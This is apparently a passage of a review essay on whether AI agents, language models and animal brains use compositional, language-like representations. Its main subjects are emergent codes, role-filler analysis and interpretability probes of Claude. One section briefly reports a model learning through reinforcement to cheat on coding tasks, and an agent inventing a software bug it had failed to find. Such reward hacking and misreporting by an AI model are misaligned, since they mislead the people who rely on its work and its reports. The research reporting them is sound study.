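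The search for names is weaker evidence than it seems, for two reasons. First, every message has eight symbols, so if a name is a whole message, a pair's message can contain it only if the two are identical. A code that reused shorter pieces would fail this test, although the other two measures might well detect those pieces. Second, Capone searched the withheld pairs, nearly all of which are equivalent to transformations the agents had already practised. A speaker that sees examples of a quarter turn followed by a half turn doesn't need to mention either, because it can use the name for a three-quarter turn. Repeating the search on the 100 new triples would be a better test.

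Even so, earlier studies also found that agents can succeed with codes that have no visible parts. Bailey and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi in which a code whose messages had to be memorised whole generalised as well as a compositional one. Bailey and colleagues also note that the agents of Chaabouni and colleagues sometimes generalised even when topographic similarity and both disentanglement measures were low. A code may have parts that these measures miss, or the listener may do much of the combining itself. Capone tested whether the executor carries out a rule one operation at a time and found no evidence that it does.

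The size of the channel may explain why names for operations didn't appear. Eight symbols from an alphabet of 32 allow about a trillion messages, but the agents trained on fewer than 1,300 rules. As in Kottur and colleagues' game with 64 symbols, the speaker had no need to reuse anything.

The training method also changed the code. The reward-trained speaker sent an operation's most frequent message in 87% of episodes, and the gradient-trained speaker did so in 56%. The difference became clearer when Capone trained speakers on a more varied set of up to 319 kinds of rule. With 239 kinds, the reward-trained speaker used only about 50 messages, each for many rules, and a decoder could identify the rule from the message 9% of the time. The gradient-trained speaker rarely repeated a message exactly, but its messages for the same rule were similar, and the decoder identified the rule 42% of the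 time.

The two speakers played the same game and had networks of the same design, but learned what to send from different training signals. An observer who saw only their messages might mistake this difference in training for a difference in thinking, with one speaker using a few broad categories and the other fine gradations. Doubling the length of the reward-trained speaker's messages or quadrupling its alphabet did not make the rules easier to identify, so a shortage of space did not limit its code.

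### Collapse to a single message

Reward training can also produce a code that carries almost no information. The 15.8% score came from speakers that learned single operations first, then pairs, then triples. When Capone mixed all three from the start, the reward-trained speaker sent nearly the same message whatever it saw, and the score fell to 2.3%. Starting with pairs gave 3.2%. Gradient training scored between 18.4% and 19.3% regardless of the order.

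This collapse sustains itself. If every message is the same, the executor learns to ignore messages. A speaker that then tries a different message gets no better result, so training has nothing to reinforce. Game theorists call this a pooling equilibrium, and Capone notes that simpler reward-learning agents also fall into it. Starting with single operations probably prevents the collapse, because the speaker then faces a few dozen equally likely rules and is rewarded immediately for sending different messages for them.

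Capone found that the mixed order also worked if training gave the speaker a bonus for informative messages. For each position in the message, the bonus is

0.1 × [H(average) − average H]

where H is entropy. The first term is the entropy of the speaker's symbol probabilities after averaging them over many episodes. The second is the entropy within each episode, averaged over the same episodes.

Suppose there are two equally common rules. A speaker that always sends "3" gets 0 − 0 = 0 for the part in brackets. One that picks "3" or "7" at random gets 1 − 1 = 0 (measuring entropy in bits), because its messages vary but don't depend on the rule. Only a speaker that sends "3" for one rule and "7" for the other gets 1 − 0 = 1. With this bonus, the mixed order scored 15.0% on new triples, about the same as the staged order. The bonus encourages the speaker to send different messages in different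 situations, but not to build them from reusable parts.

Using more names did not by itself help the agents solve new triples. Capone rewarded the speaker only for the cells that the rule changes, which raised the number of names it used for the thirty operations from 6 or 7 to between 13 and 16. But half the operations still shared one name, and the agents solved only 1.9% of new triples. Across 50 reward-trained runs, the score on new triples rose with how often a decoder could identify the triple from the message (rank correlation 0.92).

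It is hard to predict when a code will collapse. A second set of seventeen operations never produced a collapse, and none of the four explanations Capone tested accounted for the difference. In a small trial with a pretrained language model in both roles, the code collapsed in every run without the bonus, even with the staged order. With the bonus, seven of the eight saved models Capone evaluated had informative codes, and these seven solved 6 to 8% of new triples, compared with 1.3% for a control.

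Capone also compared the collapse with what happens when people pass on an invented language. In an experiment by Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008), each participant learned words for 27 meanings from the previous participant's answers. Within ten generations, the number of different words had fallen from 27 to between two and five. When the experimenters removed words with more than one meaning before passing the language on, an average of about 16 remained.

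Capone acknowledges that the resemblance is limited because the pressures and mechanisms differ. These participants were trying to learn a language, whereas the speaker was trying to help an executor. The comparison also covers only the number of different signals that survive. According to Freeborn, the participants arrived at signals whose parts could be recombined. Capone's speaker kept its messages informative, but no one has yet been able to identify parts in them.

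## Agents that receive language or composition from outside

Some agents are given language, as captions, a built-in logic or a network already trained on human writing, instead of inventing a code from symbols that initially mean nothing. Studies of these agents can show whether language-like representations help an agent that is given them, but not whether reward alone would have produced such representations.

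### Using captions to decide what is new

When rewards are rare, an agent can wander for a long time without earning any. A common remedy is to add a bonus for reaching something new. In a simple version, the bonus is 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has seen the same thing, including this time.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as the same thing. If every distinct camera image counts as new, an agent can stand in front of a red cube, turn slightly at each step and collect the full bonus each time, for a total of 100 over 100 steps. If the agent counts captions instead, all 100 images fall under "a red cube", the total drops to about 18.6, and another view of the cube adds only about 0.1. A first view of a blue ball adds ten times as much, so the agent has a reason to move on.

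Two 2022 studies, one by Tam and colleagues and one by Mu and colleagues, tested language-based novelty. Tam and colleagues guided agents in simulated 3D environments with categories taken from large models trained on images and text together. In both studies, agents learned substantially better with language-based novelty than with novelty measures that didn't use language. The advantage was especially large in tasks about relations between objects, such as putting an object on a bed or a tray.

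According to one philosophical argument, these results indirectly support a language of thought in humans. Animals use vision to act in a changing environment, so an agent that explores a 3D world faces a problem more like theirs than an image classifier does. Language-like categories help such agents, apparently because words leave out differences that don't matter for action, such as viewing angle, and capture many that do. Thinking in a language-like format could have helped our ancestors in the same way, so evolution could have favored it.

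The weak point in the argument is the step from useful categories to a language-like format. If the captions were replaced by arbitrary labels, so that every view of a red cube counted as "17" and every view of a blue ball as "42", the agent would earn exactly the same bonuses, although these labels have no parts or syntax. Even the advantage on relational tasks requires only separate labels for a cup on a bed and a cup beside it. Syntax would matter if the measure of novelty used the parts of a caption, for example by giving a smaller bonus for a cup on a tray to an agent that already knew about cups on beds and books on trays. Comparing real captions with arbitrary labels for the same categories would show how much the parts contribute.

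A novelty bonus is also part of the training signal, so it can change where an agent goes and what it learns even if the agent's own network contains nothing like the caption. People invented words for beds and trays because those categories matter to them, so whatever format people think in, it isn't surprising that the same words are useful in a simulated bedroom.

### An agent with AND, OR and NOT built in

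Researchers can also build the rules of combination into the agent. *Compositional Instruction Following with Language Models and Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that picks up objects in a grid world, following instructions such as "pick up a red object that is not a ball". The six colours and three shapes form 18 pairs. Each pair has eight instructions, and each single colour or shape has two, one plain and one negated, which gives 162 tasks.

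The agent works with value functions, which estimate the total reward that will follow from each action. It has one for each colour and shape, and each one gives separate values for going to each of the 18 kinds of object. Fixed rules combine them:

- For AND, take the smaller of the two values.
- For OR, take the larger.
- For NOT, add the highest and lowest possible values and subtract the current one.

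Picking up the right object earns 2 points, and each step subtracts 0.1. If four objects are each five steps away, going to a wanted object yields 1.5 points and going to an unwanted one yields −0.5.

| Object | Red | Key | Red AND key | Red OR key | NOT red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red key | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| red ball | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| blue key | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
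| blue ball | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

The agent heads for the object with the highest value. It needs no training on "not red", whereas Hill and colleagues' agent had to see many negated instructions before it could handle new ones.

GPT-4, a language model, translates each instruction into a logical expression. The value functions have names like "Symbol_0", which don't indicate the colour or shape each one stands for. GPT-4 proposes ten expressions for each instruction, and the agent tries each one in 100 episodes. An expression that succeeds at least 92% of the time joins a list of examples that GPT-4 can use later.

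The agent reached a success rate of 92% after 600,000 steps of practice with instructions. An agent that was given the correct expressions did no better. The comparison agent, a single network that learned all the tasks together, reached about 80% after 21 million steps. Including the 19 million steps that the compositional agent had spent learning its value functions, the two had similar total experience. When the researchers trained on half the tasks and tested on the other half, the compositional agent did about equally well on both. A comparison agent with pretrained sentence representations did significantly worse on the new tasks.

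Built-in composition clearly helped but wasn't enough by itself. When the agent used GPT-3.5, an older language model, instead of GPT-4, it did no better than the comparison agents after two million steps, even though it had the same value functions and logical rules. It found correct expressions for most of the tasks but was poor at using them as a guide to new instructions. Much of the generalisation therefore came from GPT-4, which had learned from human text.

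The agent's composition is also shallower than its logical expressions suggest. During pretraining, it spent a million steps on each of the 18 kinds of object. The researchers then built the value function for "red" by marking the three red objects as wanted and the other 15 as unwanted. "Red AND key" picks out the one object marked as wanted for both "red" and "key", which the agent had already learned to reach. The new test tasks used new logical expressions but no new coloured shapes. If a purple key were added, the agent would have to learn to reach it separately, even if it already knew purple balls and red keys. The agent does have logical operators, one of the six properties of a language-like format, but they operate on lists of wanted objects that the researchers supplied.

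### Fitting a role-filler formula to activations

Language models such as GPT-4 now underlie many agents, so the format of their internal representations matters for agents too. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether those representations consist of fillers bound to roles. In "cats chase dogs", the fillers are the three words and the roles are subject, verb and object. Their formula for the activations E that represent a whole input is

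E ≈ W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

where fᵢ is the vector for a filler, rᵢ is the vector for its role and ⊗ is Smolensky's tensor product. The matrix W and the vector b stretch, rotate and shift the result to match the network's own coordinates.

The method has four steps:

1. Choose a set of roles and label every part of every input with one of them.
2. Record the network's activations for many inputs.
3. Adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the formula's output is as close as possible to the recorded activations.
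4. Replace the activations with the formula's output, let the rest of the network run and count how often it still gives the right answer.

The last step makes this a stricter test than a probe, since the network itself must be able to use the substitute. The formula is also quite rigid. If the roles are positions counted from the left, subtracting the code for the list "Q S" from the code for "Q M Z" and adding the code for "V S" must give exactly the code for "V M Z". Most ways of assigning activations to lists would break this rule.

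McCoy and colleagues started with small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. The best roles gave each letter's position from both ends of the list. With these roles, the networks that read the substitute codes gave a completely correct answer more than 97% of the time on average, whatever the task and type of network. The formula failed when every letter had the same role, so that it recorded which letters were present but not their order. Roles based on the neighbouring letters also did worse, although there were 729 of them compared with 21 for the two-ended positions, so the good fit did not come just from having more numbers to adjust.

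The task also mattered. The formula without positions worked well when the networks learned to sort letters alphabetically, which doesn't depend on the letters' original order. This suggests that the networks encode order when the task requires it, rather than whenever the input contains it.

The researchers then tested GPT-OSS, a language model with public weights, on six tasks covering arithmetic, logic, Python code and English grammar. They replaced its activations for the varying parts of the input in all 25 layers, leaving only those for the fixed instructions unchanged. In the best version of the formula, the activations for each word encode that word and all earlier ones, with task-specific roles such as "adjective describing the object". With this version, accuracy on each task was on average at most 2.36% below the model's own.

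The researchers had to analyse each task beforehand to define these roles, so the method can't discover unexpected parts. The formula also receives the correct words and roles, so it can supply details that the real activations have lost. This probably affected another test, in which a separate network tried to reconstruct a sentence from GPT-OSS's activations for the sentence's final full stop. The network was right 71% of the time with real activations from the middle layer and 96% of the time with those produced by the formula. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the real activations have the structure in an imperfect form and the formula cleans it up. That is plausible, but the 96% doesn't measure how much the real activations contain.

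### Moving a word to another role

If a network uses roles, it should be possible to move a word from one role to another with an edit. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the researchers subtracted the formula's vector for "polite" as an adjective describing the object and added the vector for "polite" describing the subject. GPT-OSS should then respond as if the sentence were "The polite economists stopped the tourists". The table gives the success rates for several kinds of edit.

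| Edit | Success |
|---|---|
| Replace one number in a sum | 97.8% |
| Swap two numbers in a sum | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from object to subject | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause from object to subject | 95.8% |

The average over all 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%. These edits come from a general formula, so the vector for "polite" as a subject's adjective should work in any sentence of the right kind, whereas the cheese vector in the maze experiments was tied to one position of the cheese.

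In further tests with the grammar tasks, edits that respected sentence structure had high success rates and edits that respected only word order had low ones, so the model was not just treating "polite" as the second word instead of the fifth. Information about roles was also spread across the sentence. Replacing a word worked almost as well when the researchers edited only that word's activations, but changing its role worked much less well unless they also edited the activations for other words.

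Fodor and McLaughlin objected that the constituents of tensor-product codes can't cause anything. That objection is harder to maintain when subtracting one constituent and adding another changes the model's answer as predicted. However, McCoy and colleagues claim only that the network's activations have the same structure as tensor products. They leave open how the network produces those activations, so it may not compute tensor products itself.

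The network could still have learned a separate, unrelated code for each pairing, such as one for "cats as subject" and another for "cats as object". To check, the researchers withheld some pairings while fitting the formula, then tested it on inputs that contained them. For example, the fitting data might never include the letter C in third place. If pairings had unrelated codes, the formula could at best put the familiar letters in their places and guess the order of the rest. With three unfamiliar pairings, this would succeed one time in six. The formula did much better than that for nearly all the networks, though arithmetic in GPT-OSS was among the exceptions.

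These pairings were new to the formula, but the network had already been trained on them. The same limitation applies to Bernardi and colleagues' tests on monkeys. This matters because neural networks often fail on combinations that were absent from their training. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network might form compositional representations only for combinations in its training data. They illustrate this with a well-known model that stores one vector per word, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". The pattern is compositional, but the model is only a lookup table, so if "queen" had never appeared in training, nothing would have moved its vector to the right place. An agent could likewise have compositional representations of every coloured shape it was trained on and still fail on a new one.

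### Word-like states in Claude

Anthropic researchers looked for internal states in language models that correspond to single words. *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces the work by comparing these states to the thoughts that people can describe and control, unlike the brain activity that adjusts their posture. The technical paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describes the experiments.

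To build the Jacobian lens, the researchers calculated how a small change in each layer's activations would affect the words the model produces at that point or later, and averaged the result over a thousand texts. This gives every word in the model's vocabulary a direction in activation space. The lens lists the words whose directions best match the current activations. Averaging over many texts is meant to pick out the words that the activations generally make more likely, not just those the model is about to produce.

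Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, but the lens detects it in the middle layers. To test whether Claude uses it, the researchers swapped "spider" with "ant". If the activations have a strength of 3 along the direction for "spider" and 0 along the direction for "ant", the edit makes them 0 and 3 and leaves everything else unchanged. Claude then answered "6".

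On 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the corresponding new answer 70% of the time in two versions of Claude and 54% in a smaller one. To check whether the direction for "ant" worked only because it already contained some of "6", the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swaps of the intermediate word took effect about 17% of the network's depth earlier than swaps of the answer, so Claude seems to use "spider" before it has worked out the number of legs.

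A reusable part should also work in different contexts. The same edit, swapping "France" with "China", changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. In a larger test with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swaps worked in 76 of 192 cases, or 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. Failures were concentrated in cases where the original word was only weakly present, so Claude may represent numbers in a way that doesn't match the directions for single words.

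The lens can only return words, so it would make any internal state look word-like. Better evidence that these states are special comes from an experiment that didn't start from the lens. The researchers found a direction for each intermediate concept by averaging activations over several texts that implied it, then split the direction into a part the lens could express in words and a remainder. The word-like part made up only about 10 to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers prevented it from affecting the word-like part.

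Much of what Claude does bypasses these states. After Claude read a Spanish passage, its word-like states included "Spanish". When the researchers swapped this with "French", Claude identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in its language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. The name of the language was present during both tasks, but Claude used it only to answer the questions. Similarly, some robot policies encoded an object's name but did not reach for the object.

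The experiments provide good evidence of reusable parts but little evidence of syntax. If the lens lists "spider", "legs" and "eight", it doesn't show how Claude relates them. The researchers acknowledge this and say Claude may well organise these states into relations and roles that the lens can't detect. McCoy and colleagues' formula is designed to find such roles, but they applied it to other models, so the two sets of results can't be combined directly. Applying both methods to one model would show whether the word-like states act as fillers for such roles.

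### What reinforcement learning adds

Many language models are trained in two main stages. They first learn to predict text, most of it written by people. Further training, which usually includes reinforcement learning, then turns them into assistants or agents. If the agent has compositional representations, they could have come from either stage.

Most of the evidence suggests that this structure comes from the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. McCoy and colleagues found role-filler structure in seven language models, two of which, GPT-2 XL and Pythia, had learned only to predict text. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude's word-like states were present and affected its reasoning before any reinforcement learning from human feedback. They don't know how early in the first stage the states appear.

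Human text reuses the same words in different roles, so training a network to predict it strongly favors representing both the words and their roles. McCoy and colleagues note that the structure they found may depend on training data produced by symbolic systems. Human text isn't necessary, since their small networks learned only from lists of letters. But those lists also consisted of discrete symbols in definite positions, and the networks learned from correct answers. An agent that receives only camera images and rewards gets much less help in forming such structure.

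The same problem affects a broader claim about Claude. The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* reports the views of Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who developed a theory that conscious thought depends on a shared workspace in the brain. Claude developed its own version without anyone designing it, which they see as a sign that such a workspace may be a general solution to the problem of flexible reasoning. But Claude learned from text written by people, so it is not an independent case. It may have developed a similar organisation because that helps predict what people write.

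The later stage does change what these states contain. In one comparison, a user says they took 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and that the pain has gone. While reading this, the assistant version of Claude had states such as "unsafe" and "dangerous", whereas the version that had only learned to predict text had "pain" and "feels". In another comparison, the researchers told both versions not to think about a certain concept while copying a sentence. The concept usually appeared anyway, followed by words related to failure in 93% of trials with the assistant and 17% with the earlier version. These comparisons cover all of the later training, so they don't isolate the effect of reward.

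A third comparison comes closer, because it includes versions of a model from immediately before and after reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The model had first read artificial documents describing ways to cheat on such tasks. After that, words such as "fake" and "secretly" were already common among its internal states on ordinary coding requests. Reinforcement learning, during which the model learned to cheat, made these words more common, and later safety training made them less common. So reward strengthened states that text had already introduced. The researchers counted particular words and didn't measure whether the model combined them differently.

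Training on text can also change these states and the agent's behaviour without any reward. In another experiment, the researchers trained a small version of Claude to reflect on how ethical principles applied to its current task whenever someone interrupted its work to ask. They then tested it without interruptions, on tasks in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and invented one. The model's average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When they removed the directions for words related to ethics and reflection, the score rose back to 0.22.

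To isolate the effect of reward, researchers could fit the role-filler formula to the same model before and after reinforcement learning, using the same inputs. A change in the fit, or in how well it extends to withheld pairings, would be evidence that reward had altered the format. They could also use reward to train two groups of agents from scratch, one to follow instructions such as "push the cube to the ball" and the other on a version where the order of the two objects doesn't matter. If role-filler structure appeared only in the first group, that would suggest the structure depends on what the task requires, as it did when the small networks sorted letters. Training another copy of the untrained network on the correct actions instead of rewards would show whether reward made a difference.

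## Comparison with human and animal thought

Little of the evidence so far compares agents directly with people or animals. An agent could have compositional representations that are nothing like human thoughts, and it could behave like a person while representing the world quite differently. Several kinds of resemblance might count as evidence, here ranked from weakest to strongest:

1. Equal scores: the agent and the person succeed equally often.
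2. The same order of difficulty: both find the same kinds of task harder.
3. The same errors: both give the same wrong answers to the same questions.
4. The same geometry: the patterns of activity that represent things have the same arrangement in both, for example with the difference between red and blue the same for cubes as for balls.
5. The same effect of an intervention: matching changes inside both systems change their behaviour in matching ways.

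Suppose a person and an agent each follow ten instructions, such as "go to the red cube", and each fail two. If their failures were unrelated, the chance that they failed the same two would be 1 in 45. If each failure meant walking to one of three wrong objects, the chance that they also chose the same wrong objects would be 1 in 405. Shared errors are therefore much less likely than equal scores to be a coincidence. They can still result from the task itself, for example if a pink cube would look red to anyone.

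Geometry ranks above behaviour because it concerns the representations themselves, and an intervention ranks higher still because it tests whether the system uses them.

### Boards made by rules

Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines*, compared which tasks are difficult for people and for agents. Their game uses a seven-by-seven grid with one red tile showing and the other 48 tiles covered. Clicking a covered tile shows whether it is red or blue, and the player must find all the red tiles while uncovering as few blue ones as possible.

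Simple rules determined where the red tiles were. A chain grew in a straight line from the starting tile, a tree added pairs of tiles at right angles, and a loop added two-by-two squares. Each time a rule applied, there was a 50% chance that the pattern stopped growing, so repeating one rule could produce patterns of many sizes.

A player could do well by working out the rule or just by learning which tiles tend to be red when certain others are. To separate these strategies, the researchers made a second set of boards with similar statistics but without the rules. They trained a network to predict a hidden tile's colour from the rest of the board, which it did with about 99% accuracy. They then used the network to reset the colour of each tile on random boards, going through every board 20 times. These boards did not differ significantly from the rule-based ones in their number of red tiles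 or in how often adjacent tiles matched.

The researchers trained separate recurrent agents on the two sets for a million games each and tested them on new boards. Fifty people, half on each set, played the same test boards without training.

People did better on the rule-based boards than on the matched ones, while the agents did better on the matched ones. Easier matched boards would not explain this difference, because people should then have done better on them too. A general lack of skill in the agents would not explain it either. The original agent did worse than people on both sets, but a version with a convolutional layer, which helps a network learn about neighbouring tiles, did better than people on the matched boards and still did worse on the rule-based ones.

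People and agents also differed in how their performance changed during a game. On rule-based boards, people found red tiles more reliably in the second half, as one would expect if they first identified the pattern and then followed it, while the agents did not improve. On matched boards, only the agents improved. A few matched boards happened to fit the rules, and people did better on those than on the others, but the agents did no better on them.

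The agents therefore seem to have relied on statistical patterns instead of the rules. But they may have used other reusable parts, such as common arrangements of a few tiles. The result is evidence that people and these agents represent the boards differently, but not that the agents' representations lack parts. People also had years of prior experience with lines and loops, which could explain much of their advantage on the rule-based boards.

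Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison in *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning*, with eight rules, 800 people and four types of network. The rules included symmetry, copied shapes, rectangles and pyramids. Overall, people again did better on the rule-based boards, and all four types of network did better on the matched ones. But the recurrent agents did better on rectangles and crosses than on their matched boards, so a network can evidently learn to exploit some rules. People did about equally well with and without symmetry, so they apparently don't notice every rule.

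### Matching people's errors

The same researchers compared individual choices on partly completed boards. On a symmetrical board, the agent tended to click a tile that had to be blue, while most people clicked one that had to be red. On a board with a copied shape, all ten people clicked near the place where the copy belonged, and the agent clicked elsewhere. These examples illustrate the difference but aren't representative, because the researchers took them from rules on which the agent had done especially badly compared with the matched boards.

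Other networks do make human-like errors. For a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Lake and Baroni taught people a small artificial language and trained a network on many similar languages. The network was about as accurate as people and made some of the same mistakes, such as translating word by word when one word should have changed the order of the others. However, it learned from example answers (supervised training) instead of reward, and Lake and Baroni deliberately included these kinds of mistakes in the examples. The match is therefore good evidence that a network can acquire human-like biases, but not that an agent trained by reward would develop them by itself.

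### Training an agent to share human difficulties

Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022), in *Using Natural Language and Program Abstractions to Instill Human Inductive Biases*, tried to change what is difficult for agents. They first had people create four-by-four boards. Participants took turns choosing the colour of one hidden tile, assuming that a very simple rule had produced the board. The boards gradually came to reflect people's expectations, as invented languages do when they are passed from person to person.

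The researchers again used a network to make matched boards. They trained an agent only on the boards people had made, yet it did better on the matched boards, while people did better on the human-made ones.

They then trained agents to look for red tiles while also predicting a list of numbers that encoded a description of the whole board. Some descriptions came from people, who used phrases such as "U shape". Others listed the row and column of every red tile. A third kind came from computer programs that draw the board, with or without learned functions for shapes that occur often. As a further control, some agents had to predict the board itself.

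| What the agent also predicted | Boards on which it did better |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Matched |
| The board itself | No clear difference |
| Lists of red tiles | Matched |
| People's descriptions | Human-made |
| Programs without learned functions | No clear difference |
| Programs with learned functions | Human-made |

Predicting people's descriptions did more than make the agent better in general. It improved performance on human-made boards and reduced it on matched ones.

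*Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, a 2023 review, takes this as a demonstration that natural language can be a source of abstractions in human thought. That may be right, but the other rows of the table suggest that language isn't essential. The lists of red tiles were also sentences, but they did not produce the human order of difficulty, whereas programs with learned functions did, although they contained no English. Both successful kinds of description summarised the pattern instead of spelling it out.

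The sentences might have been poor training targets for a reason unrelated to abstraction. A language model trained on ordinary text turned them into numbers, and it may have given very similar numbers to lists that differed by only one tile.

An agent trained in this way has acquired a human-like order of difficulty, which is the second weakest kind of resemblance. It could have done so without representing a "U shape" as a reusable part.

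### Navigation cells as predicates

Behaviour alone can't settle what format thoughts have, so some researchers look for the answer in the brain. In *The neural ingredients for a language of thought are available*, Kazanina and Poeppel argue that the cells rodents use for navigation provide much of what a language of thought would need. They propose that individual cells compute predicates about places, comparable to RED(x) for objects.

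Border cells fire when an animal is right beside something that blocks its path. Kazanina and Poeppel treat such a cell as computing BOUNDARY(X), where X is the area to which the cell responds. What the cell represents is abstract, since border cells respond to barriers of different colours and textures and even to the edge of a 60 cm drop. One cell fired beside a new wall that blocked the animal's path, but not after the experimenters lifted the wall out of the way.

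Object cells fire near any object, familiar or not, even in the dark. An object cell keeps firing if an experimenter swaps the object for another, and stops if the experimenter removes the object. Kazanina and Poeppel interpret this as role-filler independence. The cell represents the role "object here", while other cells presumably represent which object it is.

Each head-direction cell fires when the animal's head points in a particular direction. If two cells prefer directions 90 degrees apart in one enclosure, their preferred directions will also be 90 degrees apart in another. Kazanina and Poeppel compare this with the fixed relations between meanings. For example, "small" is always closer in meaning to "medium" than to "large".

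Some cells combine two conditions. One type fires at a border only if the animal faces a certain direction, like the expression "boundary here AND facing north". But this combination is fixed, and a language of thought must be able to form new ones. Kazanina and Poeppel therefore rely more on cells that respond to a place and a direction together. In a new enclosure, such a cell may still fire when the animal faces south, but in the centre instead of the north-east corner. They conclude that the brain must compute the combination again in each setting.

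A place cell fires when an animal is in a particular location, and that location can change between enclosures, so a limited number of cells can represent many environments.

Kazanina and Poeppel also cite evidence from outside navigation. One cell in a human brain responded to photographs and drawings of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. They compare this cell to a mental name for an individual. They leave open how the brain represents "not", "or", "if", quantifiers such as "any", and predicates that relate two or more things.

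Border cells carry abstract information, but comparing them to predicates sets a low standard for what counts as a predicate. The bumper switch on a robot vacuum cleaner responds to any obstacle, whatever its colour or texture, including new ones. By the reasoning applied to border cells, the switch computes OBSTACLE(X), and so would the collision signal in Wijmans and colleagues' blind agents. Neither is much evidence about whether the system can apply the same predicate to whatever it is thinking about. A border cell responds to its own fixed area, so the X in BOUNDARY(X) is never a distant or imagined place.

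The cells that combine place and direction are more interesting, because either can change while the other stays the same. But a single cell, like the artificial neurons that matched logical formulas, can't contain separate parts for place and direction. To find such parts, researchers would have to look at how groups of cells work together.

Commentators on Quilty-Dunn and colleagues' account of the language of thought have also objected that if the six properties of a language-like format come in degrees, finding some of them in a system isn't enough to show that its format is linguistic. Place cells illustrate this, because neuroscientists have long regarded them as the basis of a mental map. If a map can have these properties, they don't distinguish maps from sentences. Even "map" may be too simple a description, since some place cells fire more when a rat faces its goal, so the rat's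 representation of where things are also contains something about where it wants to go.

### Shared colours and eye movements in monkeys

Parts that combine are more likely to be found in populations of cells. In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) trained two monkeys on three overlapping tasks. The monkeys saw a blob that varied in shape between a "bunny" and a "tee" and in colour between red and green. They reported its shape or colour by looking towards one of the four corners of the screen.

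| Task | Judgement | Look towards |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Shape | Bunny: upper left; tee: lower right |
| C1 | Colour | Green: upper left; red: lower right |
| C2 | Colour | Green: lower left; red: upper right |

C1 combines the judgement from C2 with the eye movements from S1. Once a monkey got at least 70% of trials right, the task changed without a cue, so the monkey had to use its rewards to work out which task it now faced. The researchers recorded 1,081 neurons in five brain regions, including 480 in the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in controlling behaviour.

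Their main test was a form of cross-condition generalisation. A classifier trained to read the colour from prefrontal activity during C2 also identified it significantly better than chance during C1, and so did a classifier trained on C1 and tested on C2. Classifiers for eye movements also transferred between S1 and C1. The monkeys' brains seemed to use one pattern of activity, or subspace, for colour in both colour tasks and another for the eye movements that S1 and C1 share.

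The colour classifier's transfer between tasks is unlikely to have depended on planned eye movements, even though the monkeys looked right for red and left for green in both colour tasks. The classifier trained on C2 worked on C1 from about 65 milliseconds after the blob appeared, while the eye-movement classifiers did not transfer until about 128 milliseconds. Tafazoli and colleagues report further controls for movement.

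The two parts worked in sequence. During C1, the strength of the shared colour signal on a given trial predicted the later signal for the C1 eye movements, but not for those of C2. The representations also changed as the monkeys worked out the task. When C1 followed a run of S1 and then C2, the colour classifier's accuracy rose from 64% to 69% over about 70 trials (chance is 50% with two colours), while information about the irrelevant shape faded.

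The eye-movement classifiers transferred between tasks in all five regions, but the colour classifiers transferred later and less well in three regions than in the prefrontal cortex. In the striatum, the researchers could read the colour within each task but found no significant transfer between tasks. The same brain can evidently contain both shared and task-specific codes for the same feature, so a claim that an agent's representations resemble a monkey's needs to specify the brain region.

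The design leaves out a fourth task, in which the monkeys would judge the shape and answer with the C2 eye movements. If they could do this on their first attempt, they would pass a held-out combination test. The monkeys had practised the tasks in the study for months, so the combinations were new only to the classifiers. The researchers also didn't disturb the shared subspaces, so the evidence that the monkeys use them is correlational.

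*Cognitive Control*, a review, describes experiments on people that fill part of this gap. Participants could correctly follow new combinations of familiar stimuli, rules and responses on the first trial. The review also reports that classifiers trained on brain scans of the lateral prefrontal cortex worked across familiar and new combinations. Scans are much less precise than recordings from single neurons, but in these experiments the combinations were new to the participants as well.

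Some evidence also suggests that sharing subspaces helps performance. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* reports that in the medial prefrontal cortex, greater overlap between the subspaces for two stages of a memory task was associated with better performance.

Artificial networks can develop a similar geometry. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* describes 20 networks trained on five kinds of choice. Four of the tasks used largely overlapping subspaces. The fifth, which required memory because it presented its options one after another, used a nearly separate subspace. Tafazoli and colleagues' paper on the monkey study starts from earlier findings that networks trained on several tasks reuse representations, although a SciTechDaily article about the study says that current AI systems, unlike the brain, generally do not reuse components.

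### The dispute over grid-like units

Similar activity in a network and a brain can also be misleading, as a long dispute about grid cells shows. A grid cell fires when an animal is at any of many locations arranged in a hexagonal lattice. Grid cells are grouped into modules, each with its own lattice spacing. Perturbation experiments and models link grid cells to path integration, which means tracking one's position from one's own movements.

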